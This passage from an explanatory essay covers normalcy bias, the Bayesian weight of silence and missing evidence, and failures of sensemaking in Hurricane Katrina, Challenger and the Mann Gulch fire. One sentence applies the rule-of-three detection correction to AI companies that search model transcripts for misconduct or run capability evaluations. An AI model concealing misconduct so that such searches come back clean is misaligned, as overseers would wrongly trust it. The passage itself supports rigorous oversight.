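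Later accounts often cite Thomas Drabek's 1986 inventory of sociological findings, *Human System Responses to Disaster*, for the statement that "the initial response to a disaster warning is disbelief". In 1994 Haim Omer and Nahman Alon, who had helped coordinate Israeli agencies dealing with Gulf War victims, described normalcy bias as underestimating "the probability or extent of expected disruption". They also described an "abnormalcy bias", which leads people to underestimate how well victims will cope.

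These three descriptions differ. McLuckie's is about how people interpret a sign, Drabek's is about their first reaction to a warning, and Omer and Alon's is about underestimating the danger. A householder who disbelieves a flood warning for a minute, then looks at the river and judges the danger correctly, would fit Drabek's description but not Omer and Alon's.

### The 70% and 80% figures

Popular accounts often claim that 70% or 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. Some cite io9's 2013 article *The frozen calm of normalcy bias* for the 80% figure, but the article gives a figure of about 70% and names no study for it. It lists Time magazine among its sources, and the figure most likely comes from a piece in Time.

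*How to Get Out Alive* (Ripley, 2005) divides people caught up in disasters into three groups: about 10% to 15% stay calm and act efficiently, 15% or fewer become hysterical, and the rest, at least 70%, do very little. Outdoor Life's *Your Brain on Survival* (2016) gives the shares as 10%, 10% and 80%, and credits them to the British psychologist John Leach. Ripley also drew on Leach, quoting the phrase "stunned and bewildered" from a 2004 article, *Why people 'freeze' in an emergency*. But that article concerns victims who die because they fail to move when they could have escaped.

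Zsido, Csokasi and colleagues (2020), in *The emergency reaction questionnaire*, trace similar shares to *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster*, a 1951 paper by the psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst based on psychiatric interviews with survivors. In their summary, about 15% of the survivors acted in an organized way, 15% froze, and 70% showed some disorganized behaviour. Other summaries of Tyhurst's work describe most victims as stunned, so accounts differ on whether a minority or a majority froze.

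These percentages describe what people did, not how dangerous they thought the situation was, so none of them measures normalcy bias. A passenger who sits motionless in a burning aircraft may fully understand the danger. The percentages and normalcy bias now often appear together, however. The Japanese Red Cross Society's *Be aware of gap between recognition and action to improve disaster preparedness* states that 70 to 80 percent of people will be stunned, then recommends drills to prevent delay from normalcy bias. The popular claim seems not to be based on any study that counted how many people underestimated a threat.

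### Four processes under one label

A person may carry on as normal after a warning for any of several reasons, and each needs different evidence. Bayes' rule helps to tell the reasons apart.

| Process | What it affects | What would show a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prior for ordinary events | The odds before any sign appears | Such threats are more common than the person assumed |
| Innocent reading of an ambiguous sign | The likelihood ratio given to the sign | The sign is rarer on ordinary days than the person assumed |
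| Reliance on other people's calm | An extra piece of evidence, pointing to safety | The others would have looked just as calm in a real emergency |
| Delay while seeking confirmation | The time of the response, and perhaps not the belief | Waiting cost more than the information was worth |

A strong prior against a threat and an innocent reading of its signs can produce the same belief. Suppose a smell of burning is 50 times more likely in a real fire than on an ordinary day. Ann starts with odds of fire of 1 to 4,999, gives the smell its full weight, and arrives at a probability of about 1%. Ben starts with odds of 1 to 999 but treats the smell as only ten times more likely in a fire, so he also arrives at about 1%.

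Their estimates diverge after a second sign that is just as strong as the first and independent of it. Ann's rises to 33%, but Ben's reaches only 9% because he again treats a ratio of 50 as 10. Enough evidence will overcome a strong prior fairly quickly, but someone who keeps explaining signs away learns little from each new one. An investigator can't tell from a single low estimate whether the person had a strong prior or explained the sign away.

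### Other people's calm

In the best-known experiment on the influence of calm companions, published by Bibb Latané and John Darley in 1968, students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting beside two confederates told to ignore it. Students who had not reported it said afterwards that they had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly.

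Latané and Darley also ran eight groups of three real participants. If each person had behaved like the students who were alone, somebody would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Somebody reported it in only three.

Other people's calm can be good evidence of safety if each of them has judged the situation independently. If two neighbours did so, and behaved like the students who were alone, both would sit still through real smoke only about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25), so their stillness would be a strong sign of safety. But in five of the eight groups nobody reported the smoke, which made the others' stillness weak evidence. Each person may have been waiting for the others to react.

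The experiment was small, and a student who suspects that the smoke is part of a psychology study is not really judging the risk of fire. Some may have kept quiet to avoid looking foolish, whatever they thought the smoke was. Later work supports the general effect more than this particular result. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled bystander experiments with more than 7,700 participants and found that people were less likely to help when others were present, though the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Danger may be easier to recognize, so people rely less on others' behaviour to work out what is happening.

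There is also some evidence from real emergencies. *Annotated Bibliography for Public Risk Communication* (Mileti, Bandy and colleagues, 2006) describes a survey of 415 people who worked at the World Trade Center when a bomb exploded there in 1993. The survey found that being in a large group made people less likely to respond. McLuckie thought this was especially likely in workplaces and schools, because people there wait for a cue from the organization and tend to treat the situation as normal if none comes.

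### Seeking confirmation

Disaster researchers call the search for confirmation "milling." According to a 2001 study by Drabek that Ripley cites, most people told to leave ahead of a hurricane or flood check with four or more sources, including relatives, newscasters and officials, before they decide.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this behaviour by interviewing nearly 900 people who had escaped from the World Trade Center in the attack of 11 September 2001. Ripley reports that survivors waited six minutes on average before heading downstairs, and some waited half an hour. At least 70% spoke to other people before trying to leave, and about 1,000 shut down their computers. The average may understate the typical delay, since the investigators could interview only survivors. At least 135 people never got out, though in theory they had access to open stairs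 and enough time to use them.

NIST's statistical model of the delay, which Mileti and colleagues summarize, suggests that people spent part of those six minutes responding to the danger, and that the delay is therefore a poor measure of how badly they underrated it. The model used samples of about 400 people from each tower and accounted for roughly half of the variation in when they set off. Signs that something was badly wrong led people to look for information, which led them to prepare to leave, and preparing delayed them. In the second tower, people who thought they were at greater risk also sought more information, which delayed them further. If people had been slow because they thought they were safe, those who thought they were at greater risk should have set off sooner.

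The model rests on what survivors remembered, so it can't prove that searching for information caused the delay. Some people also delayed for reasons unrelated to judging the threat minor. Ripley mentions people who were disabled or helping colleagues, and many in the second tower who were following instructions to stay where they were. The public address system in the north tower was down, according to WHYY's *What we learned about disaster response from 9/11*, and few occupants had any emergency training.

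The account of one survivor, Elia Zedeño, shows how hard it is to classify a single case. She was on the 73rd floor when she heard an explosion and felt the building lurch. She told Ripley that she had wanted someone to shout that everything was all right. Instead, a colleague shouted at her to get out, and she still walked in circles looking for things to take. Her wish for reassurance fits normalcy bias, but she also described a trance-like state, which is closer to the freezing that Leach studied.

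### The case that this is no bias

Michael Lindell, a disaster researcher quoted by Ripley, thinks initial disbelief is reasonable. Most people never experience a disaster, so when something bad happens, the sensible first thought is that it can't be one. The premises of a fuller defence are that most alarms are false, checking takes little time or effort, and ordinary explanations are usually right. If all three hold, someone who assumes an ordinary cause and then checks has made no mistake. Each premise is less likely to hold if the event gets worse during the check.

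The premise that most alarms are false is often true when an alarm starts. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 fire alarms in an office block are real, and that within five minutes somebody has explained or silenced 950 of the 990 false ones. Of the 50 alarms still unexplained, 10 are real, so the chance of a fire has risen from 1% to 20%, even though nobody has seen any smoke. An occupant who still reasons that "99 alarms in 100 are false" is using a figure that applied only when the alarm started.

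Landslide alerts in Japan show why the base rate matters. Osanai (2014), in *正常化の偏見と防災情報の有効性* ("Normalcy bias and the effectiveness of disaster information"), reports that over about five years only 1% to 2% of people evacuated after such alerts, and offers normalcy bias as one of two interpretations. However, if a landslide hits one home in every 10,000 under an alert, residents who think "it won't be us" are almost always correct. By the threshold for escalation set out earlier, leaving is still worthwhile if being caught by a landslide is more than 9,999 times as bad as a wasted trip to a shelter, which it could well be if the slide is likely to kill the whole family.

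The harm done by stopping to check depends on how fast the threat grows. If the check will settle whether the threat is real, waiting adds only the harm from acting late, and that harm replaces the harm from a miss in the same threshold. Suppose that leaving for nothing does 1 unit of harm, that waiting one minute in a real fire adds 10 units of expected harm, and that the added harm doubles with every further minute.

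| Length of the check | Extra harm if the fire is real | Leave at once if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 | 9.1% |
| 2 minutes | 20 | 4.8% |
| 4 minutes | 80 | 1.2% |
| 6 minutes | 320 | 0.3% |

Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of fire can reasonably spend a minute or two looking down the corridor, but should leave immediately if finding out would take four minutes. A check that can't settle the question, such as asking equally uninformed colleagues, is worth even less time.

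The premise about ordinary explanations is usually true of a single sign, but it can mislead people who explain several signs one by one. Suppose three signs are each nearly certain in a real fire, and each also appears on one ordinary day in five. Most people would accept an innocent explanation for each. But if the signs are independent on ordinary days, all three will appear together on only one such day in 125, so together they are strong evidence of a fire. They are much weaker evidence if one harmless cause, such as building work, would produce all three.

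Lindell's defence works well for the first reaction to a single sign, especially when a quick look will resolve it, but much less well for an alarm that persists or an event that can develop faster than people can check it. Many people seem to notice the difference. Quarantelli found that when signs of danger continue and suggest that harm is near and fairly certain, people try to confirm the threat and then seek safety.

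### Does the term explain anything?

If normalcy bias means a tendency to treat danger as normal, saying that people stayed at home because of it only redescribes their behaviour. An explanation would have to identify a cause and predict when people will and won't react.

Researchers and journalists have suggested several causes. Osanai describes the bias as a defence against stress, in which people persuade themselves that something unpleasant isn't real. That suggests people will deny more as the news becomes more frightening. Lindell attributes the bias to the rarity of disasters, which suggests that people who have lived through one should react sooner. Manuel Chea had survived a house fire and a serious earthquake, and he was probably among the first to leave the 49th floor of the north tower in 2001. But Earl Baker reviewed surveys from at least 12 hurricanes in 1991 and found that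 experience of hurricanes poorly predicted who would evacuate. Ripley mentions a third possibility, that the brain needs 8 to 10 seconds to handle each new piece of complex information, and longer under stress. This could explain why people are slow to start leaving a burning building, but not why they stay at home during two days of hurricane warnings.

A fixed human tendency also cannot easily explain how much responses vary. Baker's review, as Mileti and colleagues summarize it, found that more than 90% of residents of high-risk barrier islands and open coasts left when officials pressed them to leave and communicated this successfully. The comparable figure for Osanai's landslide alerts was 1% to 2%. Differences in the hazard, the warning and the burden of leaving probably account for much of that gap, and "normalcy bias" doesn't help predict it.

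Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, argues that the bias develops after an event, as people try to make sense of what happened, and is not strong while they face an alert. On this view, a family that finished dinner before a flood was just having dinner, and the meal looks like denial only to someone who knows the flood came. Hindsight bias would encourage people to interpret it as denial.

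Yamori's argument is a good reason to distrust stories collected after disasters, but it can't explain the result of the smoke-filled room experiment. The presence of two calm strangers changed what people did at the time, and knowledge of the outcome could not have produced that difference. The label "normalcy bias" seems most useful when it prompts a more specific question, such as whether people misread a sign, relied on each other or spent too long checking.

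### Fear of panic among officials

Researchers have found that crowds very rarely scream and trample one another in disasters, as they usually do in disaster films. In Quarantelli's account, people flee in panic only when they are in a confined space, are in immediate danger themselves, believe that escape is still possible but may not be for long, and feel alone. These conditions are more likely in a theatre fire than in a flood. Scientific American's *Crowd Control* describes how people leaving the World Trade Center in 2001 waited in line on the stairs and took turns.

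Many officials expect panic anyway. *Police and safety professionals fall for myths about people's behaviour in emergencies* (Jarrett, 2013) reports research by John Drury and colleagues in which many British professionals who plan for or respond to disasters endorsed some of the myths about crowds. This expectation is close to what Omer and Alon called abnormalcy bias. Quarantelli lists failure to warn the public, for fear of panic flight, among the consequences of these beliefs.

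An official who fears panic may describe a threat as less severe than they believe it is. In February 2020 President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the new coronavirus was deadlier than even severe flu, while in public he likened it to flu. In March, as Woodward recounts in *Rage* (2020), Trump said he had wanted to play the virus down to avoid creating a panic. Politicians may have other reasons for playing down bad news, so this may not have been his only motive.

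Officials are cautious about issuing warnings for reasons besides fear of panic. McLuckie told the Weather Service that it had little cause to worry about panic, but also described the drawbacks of warning too often: embarrassment for officials, the expense of preparations and a public that stops listening. Together with uncertain forecasts, these drawbacks had produced what McLuckie called a "dangerous hesitancy" to warn.

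The evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings is mixed. After a predicted earthquake did not occur, 46.7% of people in a survey by Atwood and Major said they would pay less attention to the next prediction, and 16.7% said they would pay more. Baker found that the great majority of people who evacuate unnecessarily for one hurricane will still leave for later ones. People may be poor at predicting how they will respond to later warnings, or they may respond differently to earthquake predictions and hurricane warnings.

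When officials understate a threat, the public has a good reason to underrate it too. Suppose a town's officials normally announce "no cause for alarm" when they put the chance of a flood below 5%. One day they put it at 30%, but they fear a stampede and make the same announcement. Residents who stay at home have drawn a fair conclusion from the announcement, and an investigator who attributes their decision to normalcy bias will have missed the officials' part in it.

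## When no evidence of harm is taken as evidence of no harm

Officials can give false reassurance without meaning to when they truthfully say they have no evidence of harm. That statement should reassure people only if officials would probably have seen evidence by then had the harm been real.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) applies the usual warning against this mistake to clinical trials that find no statistically significant difference between treatments. One of its examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, which had 100 patients although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. The trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result if one treatment was better by a worthwhile amount, and under the usual significance threshold it had about the same chance if the treatments were identical. Finding no significant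 difference was therefore about equally likely in either case, yet the investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

Altman and Bland were also uneasy about the phrase "no evidence" in public health. One of their examples was the possibility that people could catch bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") from cattle. Seven months later, the British government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new, fatal brain disease in people.

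### How far silence should reassure

Having no evidence of harm is some evidence that no harm has occurred. If a report of casualties would raise the probability of a disaster, hearing of none must lower it, at least slightly. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that the textbook examples of this supposed fallacy are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. Their strength depends on the detection probability, the chance that evidence of harm would have reached the assessor by now if the harm were real.

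Suppose an earthquake strikes a mountain region, and an official in the capital puts the chance that it has wrecked a certain town at 20%. Nobody phones the capital to say that a town is fine, so if the damage is minor, the official is certain to hear nothing. If the damage is serious, the chance of hearing nothing depends on how much time has passed. After ten minutes, few callers could have got through, so there is only a 10% chance that the official would have heard about serious damage, and a 90% chance of silence. By evening, the phones are working and lorry drivers have passed through the town, so the chance of having heard has risen to 95%, and the chance of silence has fallen to 5%.

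Suppose instead that the town has a duty officer who is supposed to radio the capital after every tremor, whatever the damage, but forgets one time in ten. A serious earthquake would probably bring down the radio mast, so the probability of silence is 0.8 if the damage is serious and 0.1 if it is minor.

| What the official knows | Silence if serious | Silence if minor | Odds after silence | Probability of serious damage |
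|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes have passed | 0.90 | 1 | 0.9 to 4 | 18% |
| It is evening and the phones work | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 to 4 | 1% |
| The duty officer has not radioed | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 to 4 | 67% |

The official has heard nothing in any of the three cases, but the answers differ because the likelihood ratio of the silence is 0.9 in the first, 0.05 in the second and 8 in the third.

Silence usually becomes more reassuring with time, because any harm is more likely to have been detected by then. If the chance of hearing nothing after a serious earthquake halves every hour, the official's 20% estimate that the earthquake was serious should fall to 11% after one silent hour, 6% after two and 1.5% after four. For a chemical that causes cancer after ten years, a first year without cases is hardly reassuring. Silence from ten villages that depend on one phone mast provides little more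 information than silence from one, because a single failure could cut them all off.

The hard part is knowing the detection probability. *Inference About Absence* gives the example of durian, a fruit with a powerful smell. A shopper who smells nothing can conclude that the shop has no durians only if they know they would smell one nearby. People know roughly how well they can smell, but an assessor facing a new kind of emergency may have little idea how quickly harm would show. An official who knows only that the detection probability is between 10% and 95% can narrow the chance of serious damage only to between 1% and 18%.

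Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that scientists who study the distant past often argue from missing evidence even when they were unlikely to find any. In Brewer's view, such arguments are still worth making because they prompt researchers to investigate related assumptions. The missing evidence is still only weak evidence of absence, but investigating those assumptions is good practice. For example, an official who hears nothing from a town should find out whether its phones work.

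### When silence is a bad sign

Silence can raise the probability of harm only if hearing something would have lowered it. In the duty officer example, any radio call should lower the official's estimate of the probability of harm from 20% to about 5%, even before the officer describes the damage.

Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, seems to have broken this rule in 1942. According to an essay on Read the Sequences, a website about reasoning, he treated the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans as an ominous sign. He would surely have counted an act of sabotage as evidence of a plot too, but sabotage and its absence can't both be evidence of a plot.

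Silence can also be informative when it comes from someone with a motive to speak. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) asked 325 people to judge a government's tax reforms after a politician from the governing party ignored a question about whether they had worked. Participants took the silence as a sign of failure, and more so when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member, or was speaking in a parliament where lying was illegal. Their average answers closely matched a Bayesian model in which a source who wants to reassure people but is reluctant to lie says nothing. By the same reasoning, a factory manager who declines to say whether a tank has leaked gives the neighbours some evidence that it has. If the company's lawyers forbid comment after every incident, the silence is no evidence either way.

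These politicians were imaginary, but other experiments also suggest that people understand the basic logic. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, give the example of a colleague, Smith, who "hasn't said that he's not coming" to a staff picnic. Smith is coming if everyone has answered the invitation, but the organizer can't tell if nobody has. Hahn and colleagues tested 72 students on similar cases and found that their confidence in a conclusion varied with the source (a library catalogue, a train timetable, medical notes or a newspaper archive). *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) reports two experiments in which people likewise took more notice of an absence they did not expect.

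So people who are falsely reassured by silence in an emergency may be reasoning logically but overestimating the chance that harm would have been detected. Experimenters usually make that chance easy to judge, but an unfolding disaster can change it without anyone noticing.

### What a clean search rules out

Sometimes an assessor needs to know how often something goes wrong, and has only a run of trials in which it never did. Suppose engineers run a machine 300 times without a failure. If it fails with probability p on each run, independently of the others, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the engineers can rule out higher rates at the usual 95% confidence level. The general formula is

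highest failure rate compatible with no failures ≈ 3 / number of trials

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The limit can still allow a lot of harm. If a million people each use the machine once, a failure rate of 1% means 10,000 failures. The engineers would need about three million clean runs, under conditions like those of real use, to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

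The rule also holds only if the engineers notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction d of them, the limit becomes 3 / (number of trials × d). With 300 clean runs, the limit rises from 1% to 2% if they miss half the failures, and to 10% if they miss nine in ten. If they can't estimate d, the clean record sets no useful limit. The same correction applies when an AI company searches transcripts of its models' work for misconduct, or gets a clean result from a capability evaluation.

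Statisticians have better ways to support a claim of safety than reporting no significant effect. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends approaches including equivalence testing, in which researchers decide how large an effect would matter and then test whether the data rule it out. The 300 clean runs, for example, rule out a failure rate of 5% but not one of 0.5%.

### What the operations center knew about the levees

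People may have "no evidence of harm" because nobody has looked for harm, or because they looked with a test that would probably have missed it. They may also have evidence but refuse to count it until someone confirms it, even if confirmation will come too late to be useful. US officials made all three errors when Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans on 29 August 2005.

New Orleans is shaped like a bowl and relies on flood banks, called levees, to keep water out. In Washington, the Homeland Security Operations Center was responsible for telling Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the White House what was happening. Its director, Matthew Broderick, already had reason to expect a flood. *A Failure of Initiative*, the report of a House of Representatives committee, quotes an analysis the department had produced the day before, which concluded that a storm of category 4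 or above would probably cause severe flooding, break the levees, or both.

*Lack of Situational Awareness*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report on the hurricane, lists messages that reached the operations center that Monday. Times are in Central Time, an hour behind Washington.

| Time | Sender | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 a.m. | The department's security adviser in New Orleans | Major flooding in parts of the city, and people trapped in attics |
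| 9:36 a.m. | The same adviser | Plaquemines and St. Bernard parishes under water |
| 10:41 a.m. | Transportation Security Administration | News from the National Weather Service of a broken levee on the Industrial Canal |
| 12:51 p.m. | Coast Guard | A breach in a levee, with 3 to 8 feet of water entering the Ninth Ward |
| 4:00 p.m. | National Weather Service regional headquarters | Two breaches, one several hundred metres long, and much of downtown and the east of the city under water |

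The time given for the last message is when the Weather Service issued it. It had reached the center by 5:25 p.m., when someone at the Defense Department's desk there forwarded it to the Pentagon.

At 5 p.m. the center sent its superiors a situation report saying that "preliminary reports indicate the levees in New Orleans have not been breached" and that an assessment was pending. The only support Senate investigators found for the claim about the levees was a statement by Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco. She had said in a video conference that morning that she thought the levees had not broken, but that this could change. The situation report was the last that Chertoff received that day, and he went to bed believing that the levees had held.

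Some of the missing evidence was already available. The Weather Service's New Orleans office had reported a breach at 8:14 a.m., and its parent agency had a desk inside the operations center. Broderick did not know whether anyone at the center was responsible for following local weather offices. The center made monitoring plans for events such as the Super Bowl but had made none for Katrina. Neither Broderick nor his deputy knew that two of the department's advisers were sending reports from Louisiana. According to Facing South's *Katrina* (2006), Broderick routinely ignored email and left as many as 700 messages unopened in the first days of the disaster.

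Broderick told investigators that the only thing he had seen for himself, on television, was people drinking and celebrating in the French Quarter. They were on Bourbon Street, which Facing South describes as near the city's highest point. A message from the following afternoon, reproduced in *A Failure of Initiative*, describes the entire city as flooded except the French Quarter and the business district. People could have been celebrating there whether or not the levees had failed, so the footage was almost worthless as evidence that the levees had held.

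Broderick also said nobody had made urgent calls or sent "flash messages" that Monday. But at 10:22 a.m. the center itself had reported that the emergency call centers for Orleans and St. Bernard parishes had shut down and evacuated. After that, a lack of calls from those parishes was what a serious flood would produce, like the missed radio call in the earthquake example.

### Waiting for ground truth

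Broderick's main defence was that the center's job was to establish "ground truth". In testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2007), he said the center should not spread rumours or react to unconfirmed first reports, which are nearly always incomplete. He had expected the situation to become clear over the next day or two. He also needed to establish whether the levees had been breached or water was only spilling over them, because the pumps might clear water that spilled over, but it would keep streaming in through a breach.

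This caution had some basis. Several of the messages probably shared a source, so they were weaker evidence than three independent sightings. The Transportation Security Administration cited the Weather Service, and the Coast Guard gave the same depth of water, 3 to 8 feet, as a Weather Service warning that morning. Centers that accept every report can also have trouble. Louisiana's emergency center received so much information that its staff could not sort the good from the bad.

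But a need for confirmation can't explain the wording of the situation report. If the center had treated all unconfirmed reports alike, it would have written that the state of the levees was unknown and that several agencies had reported breaches. Instead, it gave more weight to one governor's hesitant remark than to all of those reports. Broderick suspected the Army Corps of Engineers of exaggerating when it reported "extensive" flooding, yet he accepted reassuring pictures from CNN. Other officials at the department dismissed the reported flooding as typical of hurricanes, much as people with normalcy bias interpret warning signs as harmless.

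Hindsight bias may have affected the list the Senate investigators compiled. The department also did not give them documents from the center's individual desks. Broderick testified that some reports had said there were no breaches, and those reports might have been among the missing documents. Even so, the investigators looked for reassuring reports, and the alarming ones they found disagreed only about how bad the flooding was.

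Marty Bahamonde, a Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) official, was in a Coast Guard helicopter over the flooded city at about the time the center issued its 5 p.m. report, according to a White House review quoted in The Nation's *White House Whitewash on Katrina?* That evening he told FEMA's director, Michael Brown, what he had seen. By the House committee's count, the White House did not consider Bahamonde's account confirmed until it received the center's next situation report, another 11 hours later. Chertoff's department did not convene its group of senior officials from across the government until about 36 hours after landfall.

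The earlier rule for deciding whether to stop and check shows why such delays are hard to justify. Suppose that sending boats and buses to a dry city does 1 unit of harm, and that an 11-hour delay during a real flood does 19. Sending them at once is then better whenever the probability of a flood is above 5%. Telling Chertoff about "unconfirmed reports of breaches" would have done far less harm than sending boats if the reports were false, so it required even less evidence.

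The center did send out better information that night. Its emails described breaches from 6:35 p.m. onward, and one at 9:30 p.m. passed on Bahamonde's estimate that at least two-thirds of the city was under water. Few of the department's witnesses remembered seeing these emails. Chertoff did not use email, and nobody at the center made sure he heard the news another way. Brown had not called him either, because he thought it would be a waste of time. The department's witnesses blamed Brown for their ignorance, but the Senate report calls this only a partial explanation, since the center had other sources.

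Later in the week, thousands of people gathered at the city's Convention Center without adequate supplies. Television showed them by Thursday morning, but Chertoff at first dismissed a radio reporter's questions about them as possibly "a rumor". An official Broderick sent to check reported on Thursday evening that about a thousand people were there and had food and water. Broderick thinks the official did not realize how large the building was. The official returned on Friday and found thousands stranded. The first visit counted as confirmation from the ground, but it was less accurate than the television reports it was meant to check.

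### The flights missing from the charts

Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded on 28 January 1986, engineers and managers made the opposite mistake by ignoring an informative absence. Rubber seals called O-rings failed to keep hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. Earlier flights had returned with damaged O-rings, and NASA had come to accept such damage. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold could stop the rings from sealing. The forecast was far colder than for any previous launch.

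The earlier flights supported the warning only when people also examined those without damage. The discussion that night concentrated on the seven flights with damage to the O-rings in these joints. Their joint temperatures had been 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75 degrees Fahrenheit (12 to 24°C), and a chart of these flights shows no clear connection between cold and damage. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley added the 16 flights without damage, which people had left out because they thought those flights gave no information about the effect of temperature.

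| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 81°F | 19 | 3 |

Every flight without damage took place at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage only about one time in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because it depends on a dividing line chosen after seeing the data, but Dalal and colleagues also found a strong effect of temperature without drawing such a line. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic failure of these joints was at least 13% at 31°F (−1°C), the temperature at launch, and that waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

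The estimate of 13% is uncertain because it comes from extending a curve to 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data. Dalal and colleagues also knew which seal had failed and could concentrate on temperature, whereas the people deciding that night had other possible causes of damage to consider. But even without a precise figure, the managers could have seen that the complete record supported the engineers, because every cold launch had come back with damage.

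## Breakdowns in sensemaking: holding the wrong account, or having none

The people who argued over the Challenger launch agreed that the question was how likely the cold was to make a seal fail. In other emergencies, people have been wrong about what kind of event they faced. A doctor who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion underestimates the risk, and the diagnosis also determines which tests the doctor orders and which symptoms seem to matter.

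The organizational theorist Karl Weick studied sensemaking, the process by which groups settle on an account of unclear events and act on it. This account, called a frame, guides which facts people notice and how they interpret them.

### How people settle on an account

*Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (Weick, 1988) describes a cycle in which people notice only a few signs, guided by what they already expect, and fit them to a familiar account. They then act on that account, and their actions change what they see next. They interpret the new situation using the same account, which may now seem better supported.

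In one of Weick's examples, a gauge shows an unexpected rise in temperature. The operator might tap the gauge, call a supervisor, walk out to the tank or carry on with a tea break, and each choice leads to different evidence. An operator who decides that the gauge is faulty and stays for tea will miss any rumbling they might have heard at the tank, and may take ten quiet minutes as confirmation that they were right.

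Sally Maitlis, another sensemaking researcher, sees the same process in the first weeks of Covid-19. In the Academy of Management's *Karl Weick Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty*, she says that early categories such as "flu-like" or "airborne" shaped what governments and scientists saw next. For instance, a health service that tests only travellers will miss cases among everyone else.

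In terms of Bayes' rule, a frame limits the explanations that people consider. Enough evidence can overcome a strong prior, but an explanation that nobody has considered has, in effect, a prior probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio. More evidence only shifts belief among the explanations people are already considering.

A wrong frame can also make an event look worse than it is. *Sensemaking Revisited* (Holt and Cornelissen, 2014) cites Scott Snook's study of a friendly fire incident over Iraq, in which the expectation of hostile aircraft in a no-fly zone contributed to the downing of two helicopters.

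In Weick's work, a group may keep a frame that no longer fits, or the frame may collapse along with the roles that depend on it, so that nobody can interpret events or coordinate a response. Keeping the wrong frame can explain why people first judge an emergency minor. A collapse usually can't, because people who have lost their frame tend to know that they are in danger, but it does explain why they fail to save themselves. Fear of having no explanation may also help keep people in the wrong frame. According to the University of Michigan's *Leadership When Events Don't Play By the Rules*, people find almost any explanation soothing, because having none is more frightening.

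### The fire at Mann Gulch

Weick's best-known case, described in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993), is a forest fire in Montana that killed 13 men in August 1949. He took the facts from Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*.

Lightning had probably started the fire on 4 August. The next day the temperature reached 97°F (36°C), and the fire danger rating was 74 out of 100, which meant "explosive potential". Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote country, landed in Mann Gulch at 4:10 p.m. Their radio smashed on the ground because its parachute failed to open. They joined a ranger, Jim Harrison, who had fought the fire alone for four hours.

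The fire then covered less than 100 acres. The spotters on the aircraft thought the crew would control it by 10:00 the next morning, which made it a "10:00 fire". The men ate supper and at about 5:10 set off along the south side of the gulch to surround it. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, scouted ahead with Harrison and feared that the thick forest there could be a "death trap". Dodge told the second in command, William Hellman, to lead the crew across to the north side and down towards the river, where they would be safe. Dodge and Harrison ate quickly, and Dodge caught up with the crew at 5:40.

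Dodge then saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was coming towards them, only 200 yards ahead. Nobody else had seen it. Dodge turned the men round and led them up a steep slope through grass two and a half feet high. Flames 30 feet high were soon gaining on them at 610 feet a minute, about 7 miles an hour. Dodge shouted to the men to drop their tools. Then he lit a fire in the grass in front of them and told them to lie down in the area it had burned, where there was little fuel left for the main fire.

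None of them did, and all 15 ran for the ridge. Two, Sallee and Rumsey, got through a crevice unburned, and Dodge survived in the ashes. The other 13 died, including Hellman, who reached the ridge badly burned and lived until noon the next day. Harrison's watch stopped at 5:56, 16 minutes after Dodge rejoined the crew.

Weick finds both kinds of breakdown here. The men expected a 10:00 fire, and their companions' behaviour seemed to confirm this. The foreman had stopped to eat, and a smokejumper named David Navon was photographing flames that looked intense. The expectation also matched their experience, because a crew that puts fires out early learns little about large ones.

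In Weick's account, the collapse began with the crew's roles. Normally the foreman walked in front and chose the route, while the second in command stayed at the back and made sure everyone understood the orders. With Dodge away, Hellman had to lead, nobody took his place at the back, and the line of men spread out. The order to drop their tools then took away what made them firefighters. By the time Dodge lit the escape fire, they no longer saw themselves as a crew under his command, and they thought he had gone mad. Weick calls this a "cosmology episode", in which people lose both their understanding of events and the means to rebuild it.

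A simpler explanation for why they ran is that the men had probably never seen an escape fire. Weick found no evidence that Dodge had either, and the tactic doesn't work in forests, where Dodge had most of his experience. Even a united crew might have refused to walk into a new fire when they had a few seconds to decide amid smoke and deafening noise.

### What the record of the fire supports

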